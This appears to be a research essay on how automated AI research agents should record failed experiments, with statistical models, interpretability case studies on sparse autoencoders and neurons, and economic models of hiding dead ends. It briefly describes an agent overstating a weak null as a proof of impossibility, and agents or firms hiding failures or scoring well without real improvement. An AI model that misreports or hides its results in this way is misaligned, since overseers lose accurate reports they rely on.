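A record still saves tests when an agent sometimes ignores it. An agent that follows the record half the time and otherwise picks any of the hundred directions at random needs about 62 tests on average. It keeps more than three-quarters of the saving, and the break-even slowdown falls from 1.98 to 1.6. If its lapses always lead back to the same favourite directions, as at Amazon, it will lose more of the saving.

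Repeating a recorded failure wastes more when experiments are longer and more expensive. On Amazon's cheaper system, an experiment took 6 to 52 minutes on one graphics processor, so six wasted experiments took at most about five hours. On the other system, an experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several processors and cost about 760 times as much. Agents there wasted roughly five of more than 60 experiments on recorded failures, or 45 to 95 hours.

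Chandran and colleagues protected the two systems differently for this reason. On the system whose runs use a lot of compute, a second agent corrected the code before each run. In its first review it fixed 14 bugs, including one that would have left most of the processors idle for more than ten hours. On the system whose runs use little compute, the software let the agent try things and undid changes that failed. The researchers conclude that checks before a run are worthwhile only when runs use a lot of compute, though they note that they studied just two systems. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) predicts that shared memory should also become more valuable as agents take on longer experiments that use more compute.

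Storing dead ends may be worthwhile even for cheap work if the notes are short. *Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent, used to set 120 mathematical records, that saves each abandoned approach with the reason for abandoning it. For programming tasks with a budget of $20, its developers switched off independent review, which cost more than it was worth, but kept the memory of dead ends. They did not measure how much that memory contributed.

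People can also learn from a long run of failures. On Amazon's cheaper system, none of more than 150 experiments met all three of the team's targets at once. No single failure would have justified looking for a solution outside the model, but from the full run the researchers concluded that the targets conflicted. They solved the problem by adding a processing step outside the model, which the agent could not have done.

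### Getting a report to the agent that needs it

A record helps an agent only if the agent finds the relevant part. This is why copying every finding into each agent's workspace worked better for Wen and colleagues than a database. They had tried a keyword search tool and one that accepted more elaborate questions, but agents still typed little more than keywords into the second. Agents that could browse the files freely came across useful findings they would not have known to search for. The researchers made this comparison in development runs and did not confirm it at full scale.

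The difficulty with keywords is worse for failure reports, because an agent about to repeat a mistake under a new name has no reason to search for the old one. If it misses half of the relevant reports, it does about as well as the agent that follows the record only half the time. Copying everything avoids this while the record is small, but a record that grows to thousands of failures will eventually be too long for an agent to read, and somebody will have to decide what to leave out. Bhutani and colleagues' system keeps at most 100 records and deletes the worst failures first, so the agents would lose their clearest warnings before any of their successes.

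*AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes agents that record the conditions they tested, the remaining uncertainty and links to the underlying files. They also record what they observed separately from how they interpret it, so a reader can accept the observation but doubt the explanation. In the screw puzzle, such a record would at least have separated "the screw did not move" from "the click did not register".

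Bhutani and colleagues also warn that a system that judges every modification by one score will record anything that lowers the score as a failure, including changes that make an agent more cautious. Later agents will then avoid those changes, and agents that learn better from the record will avoid them more reliably.

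## What it costs to show that an approach fails

In the search model, a single test was enough to tell whether a direction worked. Real tests are noisy, so an agent can see no improvement and still not know whether it has reached a dead end. To help later readers, it can record the attempt by saving the settings and scores, explain the failure by finding out why the score didn't rise, or confirm the failure by repeating the test until bad luck is no longer a plausible cause.

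Recording a failed result takes almost no time. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which software stores the result of every seed without any effort from the agent. Explaining why an attempt failed takes longer. In Wang's experiments, a record with reasons used slightly more tokens than the failed attempt, though tokens are a small expense when the attempt involves hours of training. Confirming that an approach fails usually takes the most work, because it requires many more runs. An agent can therefore write "inconclusive after two runs" about every direction it drops, but often can't do enough runs to establish that a direction does not work.

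### How many runs a firm failure takes

An ordinary significance test assumes that a new method makes no difference and asks whether the data contradict that. With few runs, the data rarely contradict anything, so a non-significant result is poor evidence of failure. An equivalence test reverses the assumption. The researcher chooses the smallest improvement worth having, δ, assumes that the method achieves it, and checks whether the data rule that out. (A full equivalence test also rules out harm of the same size, but a failure report needs only the upper limit.)

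The test compares two arms, one made up of runs with the new method and the other of runs with the baseline. Each arm needs about

*n* = 2(σ/δ)²(*z*₀.₉₅ + *z*₀.₉₀)²

runs, where σ is the run-to-run spread, the standard deviation of scores when only the random seed changes. The value *z*₀.₉₅ = 1.645 keeps the chance of writing off a method that really achieves δ to 5%. The value *z*₀.₉₀ = 1.282 gives a 90% chance of confirming the failure of a method that does nothing.

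If the smallest improvement of interest equals the run-to-run spread, each arm needs 18 runs. If it is half the spread, each arm needs 69, because halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The next table compares these numbers with a quick screen of two or three runs. The table assumes that the researcher already knows the spread. Two or three runs are too few to estimate it well, so real screens are even weaker than the table shows.

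| Runs per arm | Largest gain still plausible if both arms score the same | Chance that a gain of σ is not significant | Chance that a gain of σ/2 is not significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6σ | 74% | 87% |
| 3 | 1.3σ | 66% | 85% |
| 18 | 0.5σ | 9% | 56% |
| 69 | 0.3σ | Under 1% | 10% |

An agent that runs three seeds per arm and calls every non-significant result a failure will discard about two-thirds of the methods that improve the score by one standard deviation.

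The burden of extra runs depends on how much training each experiment needs. In the weak-to-strong work, Wen and colleagues chose models small enough to train in under two hours. Three runs per arm would take up to 12 hours of training across both arms, 18 would take up to 72, and 69 would take up to 276. One of their agents' best methods trains sixteen copies of the model and combines their answers, so 18 repetitions would mean training 288 models in that arm alone, though combining the copies probably also makes the score steadier, which would reduce the repetitions needed. On Amazon's larger recommendation system, where an experiment took 9 to 19 hours, 36 runs in sequence (18 per arm) would take two to four weeks.

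If a lab has already run its baseline many times, it can reuse those results, and the new method then needs only about 9 runs instead of 18, or 35 instead of 69. This works only while the data, code and scoring program stay the same.

### When a quick screen is enough

A screen works much better if the agent stops requiring statistical significance. Suppose the agent runs three seeds per arm and drops a direction unless the new method leads by about a third of σ. It will then drop 20% of the directions with a true gain of σ and keep 35% of the dead ends.

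Suppose a direction starts with a 10% chance of providing that gain. Failing the screen lowers the chance to about 3%, and failing an 18-run equivalence test instead would lower it to about 0.6%. At either probability, a reader choosing what to try next would usually try something else first, so the first three runs provide most of the useful information.

In the model with 100 directions, a bare list of failures was worth making only if it slowed researchers by a factor of just under two at most. Running 18 seeds per arm instead of three makes a researcher six times slower, so confirming every dead end takes far more time than the list saves. A confirmed failure is worth more when it covers many directions. If 15 extra runs per arm established that a family of ten directions was hopeless, they would spare later agents nine screens of three runs each, or 27 runs per arm.

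The agent still has to describe the result accurately. A useful entry might read: "Two seeds per arm, no difference in score, gains up to 1.6σ not ruled out." Writing this takes no more compute than writing "does not work", and a reader can later combine the result with other weak ones. The agent that gave up on detectors after six attempts had enough evidence for an entry like this, but it wrote a proof of impossibility instead.

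### False nulls in a long search

False nulls also reduce the value of the record. Suppose again that exactly one of 100 directions works, but that each test has a 20% chance of missing it. Agents with a shared record work through the list and start over if they find nothing. On average, they complete 0.25 failed passes of 100 tests each and then need 50.5 tests in the successful pass, for a total of 75.5 tests. Agents without a record have a 0.8% chance of success on each test and need 125 tests on average. The break-even slowdown therefore falls from 1.98 to 1.66.

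| Chance that a test misses the working direction | Average tests with a record | Average tests without one | Break-even slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.5 | 100 | 1.98 |
| 20% | 75.5 | 125 | 1.66 |
| 50% | 150.5 | 200 | 1.33 |
| 67% | 250.5 | 300 | 1.20 |

For long lists, a candid researcher breaks even with a memoryless one when it is about 2/(1 + *q*) times slower, where *q* is the chance that a test misses the solution. A candid researcher that is 1.5 times slower therefore does worse once *q* exceeds about a third. *q* is above that level in three-seed tests where a result must be statistically significant to count.

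These figures assume that somebody rechecks the list. If agents treat every recorded failure as final, they stop after 100 tests with a 20% chance of having lost the solution for good. Agents without a record would have been slower but would eventually have found it. Advocates of speed point to this danger, and labeling a result "inconclusive" is an easy way to guard against it because the direction stays on the list.

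Testing each direction twice before moving on reduces the chance of missing the solution in one pass to 4%, but the search takes 108.5 tests on average instead of 75.5, since nearly all the second tests go to real dead ends. If all directions start out equally promising, it is better to test each one once before retesting any.

Screening also saves runs when the laboratory confirms the directions that pass. If it screens each direction with three seeds and gives those that pass 15 more runs per arm, the search takes about 630 runs per arm on average. Giving every direction 18 runs per arm from the start takes about 910, ignoring the few errors in those larger tests.

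All of this assumes that misses happen by chance and that a second test can correct them. If a test misses the solution because of a bug or an unsuitable measure, repeating it will produce the same false null, and an equivalence test will confirm that null with high statistical confidence. Researchers can find that kind of mistake only by explaining the failure.

### Scope and expiry

A failure report can be correct and still mislead a reader who works under different conditions. For example, the reinforcement learning methods that failed for Wen and colleagues might work on larger models. Conversely, strategies for understanding very simple AI models stopped working on real language models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026). A report should therefore state its scope, including the model, data, tools and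 measure of success, and list the changes that would justify another test.

After each run, Liu and colleagues' system saves lessons from failures, each with a severity score and a suggested remedy, and it gives older lessons less weight. The default half-life is 30 days, so after three months a lesson has an eighth of its original weight. This prevents old failures from blocking a research direction forever, but age is a crude guide to whether a failure still applies. A failure caused by a small model's weakness may stop applying as soon as a larger model is available, while a fault in the data remains until somebody fixes it.

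Recording why approaches failed greatly reduces the number of runs needed to recheck them. Suppose a laboratory has 100 failure reports from a small model, and two of the failed approaches would work on a new, larger one. Screening all 100 with three runs each takes 300 runs. If the reports include causes, and only 20 list the small model's limited ability as the cause, including the two that would now work, the laboratory can screen only those 20, which takes 60 runs.

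Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has two recent, prominent cases of researchers turning away from an approach. Neither involved automated researchers writing or reading the reports, but both show how a limited negative result can come to be treated as a much broader one.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers hope that each one matches a concept people can recognise. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared the SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity. Some of the test prompts used jailbreaks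 absent from the training data.

The probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. One using about twenty features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

The team then checked whether the SAEs had done poorly because of how they were trained. The original SAEs had learned from general text, so the researchers retrained some from scratch on chat conversations and fine-tuned others. They also tried resetting some of the features and adding prompts from the task. Training on chat data closed only about half the gap between the SAEs and the probes, and the other variations made little difference.

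The researchers also found a partial explanation. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity did worse on unfamiliar prompts too, which suggests that the SAE was discarding relevant information. But the researchers could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model had no such single concept. They add that it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental problems with SAEs from fixable ones.

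The team stopped giving priority to basic research on SAEs, but kept them as a tool and wrote that they were "not committing to giving up on SAEs". They did not think any single negative result was a strong reason to change course, and they relied partly on other groups' failures. They said they would return to the research if, for example, there were significant progress on the method's core problems. They published these conclusions as informal notes because they did not think the work suited a paper, which shows that a laboratory can publish a useful failure report without writing a full article.

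Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple alternatives matched sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on several tasks, but they could not rule out that SAEs were useful for others. Part of the work in such studies is building strong baselines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising early results that disappeared whenever the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. A quick test would have produced false wins for SAEs, and running more seeds would not have helped because the problem was weak baselines.

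Google DeepMind kept working on SAEs. In December 2025 it released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models that includes SAEs for every layer, according to Google's *Gemma Scope* page. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* reports that producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. This is consistent with keeping SAEs as a tool, but it is a large effort for a method that the interpretability team had called unlikely to be a game changer.

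The evidence against SAEs has continued to grow. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. Recovering features is what SAEs are supposed to do, so this failure is broader than a poor score on one task. But the result comes from artificial data, and people can still use an SAE that finds only some of the features to look for problems in a dataset, as Smith and colleagues did successfully.

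### The return to individual neurons

SAEs became popular because an earlier direction seemed to have failed. Researchers had hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time, but many neurons appeared to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic reported that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding and offered SAEs as an alternative. Its evidence included a small one-layer language model. That year, an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, even by its most generous measure.

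Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers, including himself, had misread this evidence. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs.

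The old failure reports went wrong for different reasons. Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, which would make it a false null from the start. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes Cammarata admitting that he had seen the images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what they had in common. The finding about InceptionV1's last layer was more accurate but narrow. Almost none of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret, and retraining the original design still produces messy deep layers. When Cammarata added later improvements to the design, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

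For language models, the tools seem to have mattered a great deal. Zvi warns that the 1.7% of 2023 and the 90% of 2026 are not directly comparable, since the models and the measures both differ. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) gives a better comparison. Cammarata used modern AI tools on GPT-2 XL, the same model as in 2023, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. With the model unchanged, most of the apparent improvement must come from better tools or a looser definition of success. Model size may explain some of the rest, because Cammarata finds that larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise.

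Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on its SAE study, thinks the definition is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. If "one main job" can include a concept and its offshoots, some of the old failures have become successes only because the standard changed. A failure report with a precisely stated standard would at least let readers tell whether a later success reflects a better result or a looser standard.

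A clearer false null came to light before Cammarata's essay. Researchers who trace circuits look for the smallest set of components that can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task, and they had found that circuits made of neurons were far larger than circuits made of SAE features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced this to two choices in the earlier tests. One was to measure the output of each block of neurons, which mixes the neurons' contributions together, instead of each neuron's activity. Measuring the neurons directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

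The earlier tests had also used a noisy method for estimating how much each component mattered. With a better method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is"), and neurons did as well as SAE features. The better method also took less computing, because it needed one backward pass through the model instead of ten. Somebody had to question the measurement to find either problem, because more runs of the original test would never have exposed it.

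*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) addressed three reasons for the move away from neurons: a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept changes between layers, and facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, and the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented related concepts.

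One example is a neuron that adds the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is the Gospel writer. An automatic description of when this neuron fires did not mention "John". The two contexts have little in common, so the old observation is still true, but the inference that such a neuron must be unintelligible is now weaker. A report that recorded the observation separately from the conclusion would have needed less revision.

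Some researchers had not given up on neurons, although the direction had lost attention and funding because most new tools used other units. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, cites eight earlier studies that still treated neurons as meaningful units, five of them from 2024 or later. It also provides firmer measurements than the essay. In the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

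Whether neurons count as a success depends on the task. Shone and Dunlap find in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is close to the test that SAEs failed in 2025, and a laboratory that ran only this test might have dropped neurons too. But the neurons needed no additional training or labels, steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

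## Whether researchers should report everything: models from human science

Published negative results helped turn interpretability researchers away from studying neurons, and some of those results were wrong. A field could conceivably learn faster if researchers left some negative results unpublished. Researchers in several disciplines have modeled this question mathematically. They reach different conclusions, largely because they try to save different things, such as papers, experiments or readers' time. Their models describe human scientists and firms, but the assumptions are explicit enough to compare with how AI agents work.

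### Fewer papers or fewer experiments

In *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, de Winter and Happee (2013) simulated a field in which every study measures the same true effect of 0.3 standard deviations in 50 people. In one version, researchers publish every study. In the other, they publish a study only if its result differs significantly from the average of those already published. Readers in both versions estimate the effect by averaging the published results.

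After 40 papers, the selective field had the more accurate estimate. Across 5,000 repetitions, its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0170, compared with 0.0222 under full reporting. Full reporting needed 68 papers to reach 0.0170. Selection works here because it corrects errors in the published average. If that average is too low, more studies land significantly above it than below it, so the next paper will probably raise it.

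However, the selective field ran 704 studies on average to produce its 40 papers. If it had published them all, the standard deviation would have been 0.0053. Compared with publishing everything, selective publication reaches the same accuracy with 28 fewer papers but 636 more studies. It therefore saves resources only if writing and reading one paper takes more resources than running about 23 studies.

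The reply by van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014), *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*, focuses on the number of studies. They also simulated a field where the true effect is zero and researchers stop once the published average rules out an effect of 0.2 or more. This simulation is the closest in the dispute to a search that has reached a dead end.

| | Full reporting | Selective reporting |
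|---|---|---|
| Effect of 0.3: papers for equal accuracy | 68 | 40 |
| Effect of 0.3: studies conducted | 68 | 704 |
| No effect: papers before researchers stop | 3.84 | 8.36 |
| No effect: studies conducted | 3.84 | 113.95 |

When there is nothing to find, selective reporting takes about 30 times as many studies, and it does not even save papers.

Van Assen and colleagues also object that de Winter and Happee measured accuracy across thousands of simulated literatures, whereas a real reader has only one. Results in a selective literature disagree sharply because only outliers get published. A standard analysis that allows for real differences between studies gives a standard error of 0.051 after 40 papers, compared with 0.023 under full reporting. Readers may then waste time looking for other causes of disagreement that comes from the selection.

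De Winter and Happee themselves "do not encourage selective publication". Their result depends on researchers testing each finding against the current average. If researchers instead publish whatever differs significantly from zero, which van Assen and colleagues consider more typical, the estimate settles at about 0.4 rather than 0.3, and further papers do not correct it.

### How false claims become accepted

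Researchers usually test a claim until they decide whether it is true, and rarely settle a question by averaging many measurements of one effect. In Nissen and colleagues' model of this process, researchers test a claim repeatedly and publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their beliefs as if every result had been published, until they are confident enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it.

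Suppose a test supports a false claim 5% of the time and misses a true one 40% of the time. Each positive result then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12, and each negative result multiplies them by 0.42, so it takes about three negatives to cancel one positive. If the claim is false, tests produce 19 negatives for every positive. Readers who see all the results will almost certainly reject the claim. If they see every positive but fewer than about three of every 19 negatives (15%), further testing makes them, on average, more confident in the false claim.

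Simulations by Nissen and colleagues give a similar threshold. With these error rates and a demand for 99.9% confidence, readers will probably accept a false claim unless researchers publish negative results at least 20% as often as positive ones. Below that threshold, asking for more evidence does not help, because additional papers are misleading on average. Real publication rates can be this low. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, while only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative and another 5 were published as positive.

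Publishing failures cannot fully make up for inflated successes. Suppose tests miss a true claim 20% of the time, and readers believe the false positive rate is 5%. If the rate really is 5%, researchers need to publish about 9% of negative results to keep belief in a false claim from rising on average. If the real rate is 25%, because researchers try several analyses and report the best, they need to publish about 59%. Once the real rate exceeds 36%, belief in a false claim rises on average even if they publish everything. An agent could therefore list every dead end and still mislead its readers by presenting lucky runs as ordinary successes.

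In this model, readers almost always accept true claims when researchers report everything, so false nulls do little harm. But the model assumes that readers know how often the tests miss real effects. The three-seed comparisons described earlier detect a gain as large as the run-to-run spread only about 34% of the time. If readers believe the figure is 80%, a method that works will slowly lose support on average, even when researchers report every test.

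Nissen and colleagues also tried a compromise in which negative results become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance. This greatly reduced the number of false claims that readers accepted. It also focuses failure reports on ideas that readers already favour, where the reports are most useful.

### Failed ideas and failed replications

How a failure should be treated may depend on whether anyone has already reported a success. McElreath and Smaldino (2015) examine this in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*. In their model, researchers either test a new hypothesis or retest a published one, chosen at random. Readers judge each hypothesis by its tally, the number of published positive results minus published negative ones.

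Withholding the failures of new hypotheses had almost no effect on how reliable a given tally was, and sometimes improved it. Withholding failed replications made the tally less reliable. To see why, suppose 10% of new hypotheses are true, tests detect a true one 80% of the time, and the false positive rate is 5%. If a new hypothesis fails its first test, the chance that it is true falls from 10% to about 2%. Readers expected it to fail, so they learn little. If it passes, the chance rises to 64%, and a failed replication then lowers it to 27%, a drop of 37 percentage points compared with eight for the failed first test.

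Publishing every failure also has a disadvantage in this model. With the same numbers, seven out of eight new hypotheses fail their first test. If researchers publish them all and choose at random what to retest, they spend most of their replications on ideas that are probably false.

McElreath and Smaldino suspect that they understate how much the failures of new hypotheses matter, because their model ignores the effort researchers waste when they unknowingly repeat one another's failures. The model therefore leaves out the main benefit that failure reports had in the search through a hundred directions. They add that publishing everything may be the best policy if there are few hypotheses to test. Anthropic's agents were close to this situation in their work on sycophancy.

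Nissen and colleagues also object to the tally because it throws away information. If false positives are very rare and tests often miss real effects, one negative result is weak evidence against a hypothesis, while three positives and four negatives are strong evidence for it. But both records have a tally of −1. Hiding some negatives can therefore improve the judgements of readers who see only the tally, but readers who see both counts do better with the full record.

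The crowding also happens only because researchers choose at random what to retest. If they can sort the record, they can skip the unpromising failures without anyone withholding them.

### Rivals who hide dead ends

Unlike these models, Akcigit and Liu's explains why a researcher would want to hide a failure. Two firms can each work on a risky research line, which may be a dead end, or a safe line with a smaller but certain reward. Each firm can see its rival's successes, but not the rival's dead ends or which line the rival is working on. A firm that finds a dead end moves to the safe line and says nothing, to delay its rival's move there.

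This secrecy leads firms to repeat known dead ends and also to switch too early. A firm that hears nothing for a long time begins to suspect that its rival has found a dead end, and it may abandon a line of research that works.

How quickly that suspicion grows depends on the rival's speed. If *p* is the initial chance that the risky line is good and the rival finishes its research at a rate of *λ* per month, then after *t* months without news the chance is

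*p* / (1 + (1 − *p*)*λt*).

Akcigit and Liu's 2013 working paper illustrates this with figures from the drug industry. The risky line starts with a 17% chance of being good, and the faster firm finishes at a rate of 6.5% a month. After 36 months without news from the faster firm, the slower firm's estimate of that chance has fallen to just under 6%, and it moves to the safe line, even though the faster firm may not have finished. If the firms shared their dead ends, the slower firm would not treat silence as bad news and would have no reason to leave.

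In the same example, firms that hide their dead ends spend 14.9 years on risky research for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they cooperate. Each drug costs $499 million instead of $382 million. Measured in research time, sharing would therefore be worthwhile as long as it made the research take less than about 1.35 times as long. Most of the loss in the firms' joint value comes from firms repeating each other's work. But Akcigit and Liu warn that this measure leaves out consumers, who wait longer for a drug when a firm switches too early.

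Even a small prize causes most of this loss. If the safe line yields only $1 more than it costs, each firm still prefers to keep its rival away from that line, and together they lose $19.3 million, or 12% of what they could have earned. If the safe line yields nothing, they have no reason to hide anything.

The remedy can be cheap for the same reason. Akcigit and Liu describe a scheme in which a firm that reports a dead end receives a payment from its rival. When the safe line yields $1, payments of about 50 and 20 cents are enough to make both firms report at once. When the safe line yields $10 million, the payments rise to $4.7 million and $1.8 million. They do not present the scheme as practical, since the right payments depend on details of the model, and firms must be able to prove that they have found a dead end, or they could collect the payment for research they never did.

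Researchers who are not competing for a prize can share dead ends freely. Akcigit and Liu mention the Polymath Project, in which 27 mathematicians worked publicly on an unsolved problem. The mathematicians posted more than 800 comments, including many failed ideas, and solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days.

### When silence makes rivals cautious

Hidden failures can also slow a race that is moving too fast. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms that compete to be the first to invest in a risky project. While waiting, each firm may privately discover that the project is bad. A firm that sees no rival investing has to consider that a rival may have discovered this. Being first is then a bad sign (the winner's curse), so each firm waits longer and gathers more evidence of its own.

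Suppose two firms face a project that has an even chance of being good, and investing costs 70% of what a good project pays, so each firm breaks even once it is 70% confident that the project is good. If both disclose every failure, the absence of failures at either firm is evidence that the project is good, and they reach 70% in half the time it would take one firm alone. Neither waits longer, because the other would invest first. If they keep failures private, they invest later but are still only 70% confident. Either way, there is a 21% chance that somebody invests in a bad project.

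Secrecy therefore delays bad investments without making them rarer. A regulator who worries about failures more than the firms do might still value the delay. Disclosure leaves the firms no better or worse off on average, because competition cancels out whatever they gain from better information. If somebody could set the timing for both firms, the firms would wait for more evidence, and disclosure would make them better off.

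This result holds only if the firms are alike and the winner takes everything. A firm that discloses less than its rival has an advantage, because it learns from the rival's failures while revealing fewer of its own. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that total value is highest when the firms differ most in how much they disclose. A rule that makes both disclose more can therefore backfire, especially when competition is severe. They advise reducing the winner's advantage first and then encouraging disclosure.

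They also cite evidence that when a drug company abandons a project, companies with projects based on similar technology become more likely to abandon theirs, even though they have one fewer competitor. Whether this helps depends on whether the first company was right to give up.

### Which results deserve attention

Even researchers who want to share everything have to compete for readers' time. *Which Findings Should Be Published?* (Frankel and Kasy, 2022) asks which results a journal should publish when each one takes some of its readers' attention. In their model, readers make a default decision if they see no new study. A result is worth publishing only if it improves that decision enough to justify the attention it takes.

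When readers choose a quantity, such as a tax rate, and their losses grow with the square of their error, the journal should publish a study if

|*X* − *μ*| ≥ (1 + *S*²/*σ*²)√*c*.

Here *X* is the study's estimate and *S* its standard error, *μ* is what readers expected and *σ* their uncertainty, and *c* is the cost of attention. The result therefore has to be surprising, and more so when the study is less precise. If *σ* is 1 and *c* is 0.25, a study with a standard error of 0.5 has to differ from expectations by at least 0.625, while one with a standard error of 2 has to differ by at least 2.5.

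A failure can easily pass this test. In the earlier choice between A and B, only a negative pilot of A changed the laboratory's decision, so the positive pilot is the "null result" in Frankel and Kasy's sense. For a laboratory that preferred B, only a positive pilot of A changed the decision, so no single selection of results can serve both laboratories well.

Results that change nothing now can still prevent a later mistake. Frankel and Kasy add a second period to their model, in which another, noisy study arrives. Readers who have already seen a precise null result are less likely to overreact to the later study. If readers' initial uncertainty and the later study's standard error are both 1, a null result with a standard error of 0.5 is worth 24 times as much as one with a standard error of 2. Applied to research agents, the same calculation would favour publishing a few thorough failure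 reports over many quick ones, particularly on topics where noisy studies will follow.

Selecting studies by their results makes the published numbers harder to trust. Suppose a journal publishes only estimates that differ significantly from zero. If the true effect is zero, none of the 95% confidence intervals it publishes will contain the truth. Frankel and Kasy prove that readers can take published estimates at face value only if the decision to publish does not depend on those estimates. The journal can still choose the more precise studies, but it has to trade the usefulness of individual results against the reliability of the record.

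Frankel and Kasy do not argue for discarding the other results. They would want researchers to publish everything, including raw data, if readers had unlimited attention. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Frankel defended highlighting surprising studies when a gatekeeper has to decide where readers focus. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands* (Kasy 2021) considers a "functionally differentiated" publication system, in which different outlets serve different purposes. One outlet could hold the whole record while another draws attention to the results most likely to change a decision.

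### Which assumptions fit AI agents

De Winter and Happee's trade-off depends on how much a paper costs relative to a study. Human researchers may spend weeks writing a paper, but an agent can write one in minutes, so most of the cost comes from reading it. The earlier estimates were about $5 in model use for a half-hour test and $25 for ten minutes of a person's time. At those rates, a report that five people each read for ten minutes costs about as much as 25 tests, ignoring the cost of the graphics processor. That is just above the point where selective reporting started to save resources, which was when a paper cost 23 times as much as a study. If the readers are agents, or each test takes several days, the ratio falls far below 23.

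The self-correction in their model is less likely to carry over to automated alignment work, because it requires researchers to publish surprising results in both directions. An agent on a leaderboard usually compares its score with the best so far and gains nothing from showing that the leading method is worse than it looks, so the top score can rise through luck but cannot fall.

Agents have no careers to protect, so the rivalry in Akcigit and Liu's model need not exist within a laboratory, but a leaderboard that ranks agents individually can recreate it. Akcigit and Liu's $1 example suggests that the reward does not have to be large, provided the agents actually try to maximise it and others could use the shared failures to overtake them. Rewarding every agent for the group's progress would remove the motive to hide failures. Companies would still compete with one another whatever their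 agents do, and a company might keep a safety method's failure to itself so that rivals lose time on it.

A similar race to the one to invest can arise between two companies that plan to release powerful models relying on the same unproven safety method. If each knows that the other would disclose any failure, the absence of bad news makes both more confident, and competition may lead them to release sooner. The public bears some of the harm from a bad release, so it would want more caution than the companies do, as the regulator did in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model. But secrecy would only postpone the bad releases. If the companies agreed on how much evidence a release requires, they could use what they learn from each other's failures to make fewer bad releases.

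All the models that count evidence treat tests as independent, which is doubtful for copies of one agent. In Nissen and colleagues' first example, one positive result multiplied the odds that a claim was true by 12, so three independent positives would multiply them by 1,728. If three copies of an agent make the same coding mistake, their three results should count for little more than one. Likewise, ten reports that a direction failed may reflect a single misunderstanding. Reporting everything does not solve this, although readers can detect it more easily if the reports describe the code and settings.

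The attention problem is likely to be worse with agents than with people, because agents can produce so many reports. Anthropic's agents made 1,601 attempts in their searches on ten alignment failures. At ten minutes per report, a person would need about 267 hours to read them all, which would cost $40,000 at $150 an hour. An agent could read them for roughly $1,100 and pass on the 80 most relevant reports to a person, whose time would cost another $2,000. What the person sees then depends largely on how the agent defines relevance. If it picks the reports with the highest scores, the person sees little more than a selective researcher would have reported. An agent that instead picks the reports most likely to change the person's next decision will include many that describe failures of popular methods.

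## When success is hard to recognise

In the search through a hundred directions, a test could miss the solution, but a reported success was always real and ended the search. Alignment researchers often can't count on a reported success being real. A method can score well without improving the model's behaviour, and there may be no safe way to check whether it did.

### Why a direct test may be too dangerous

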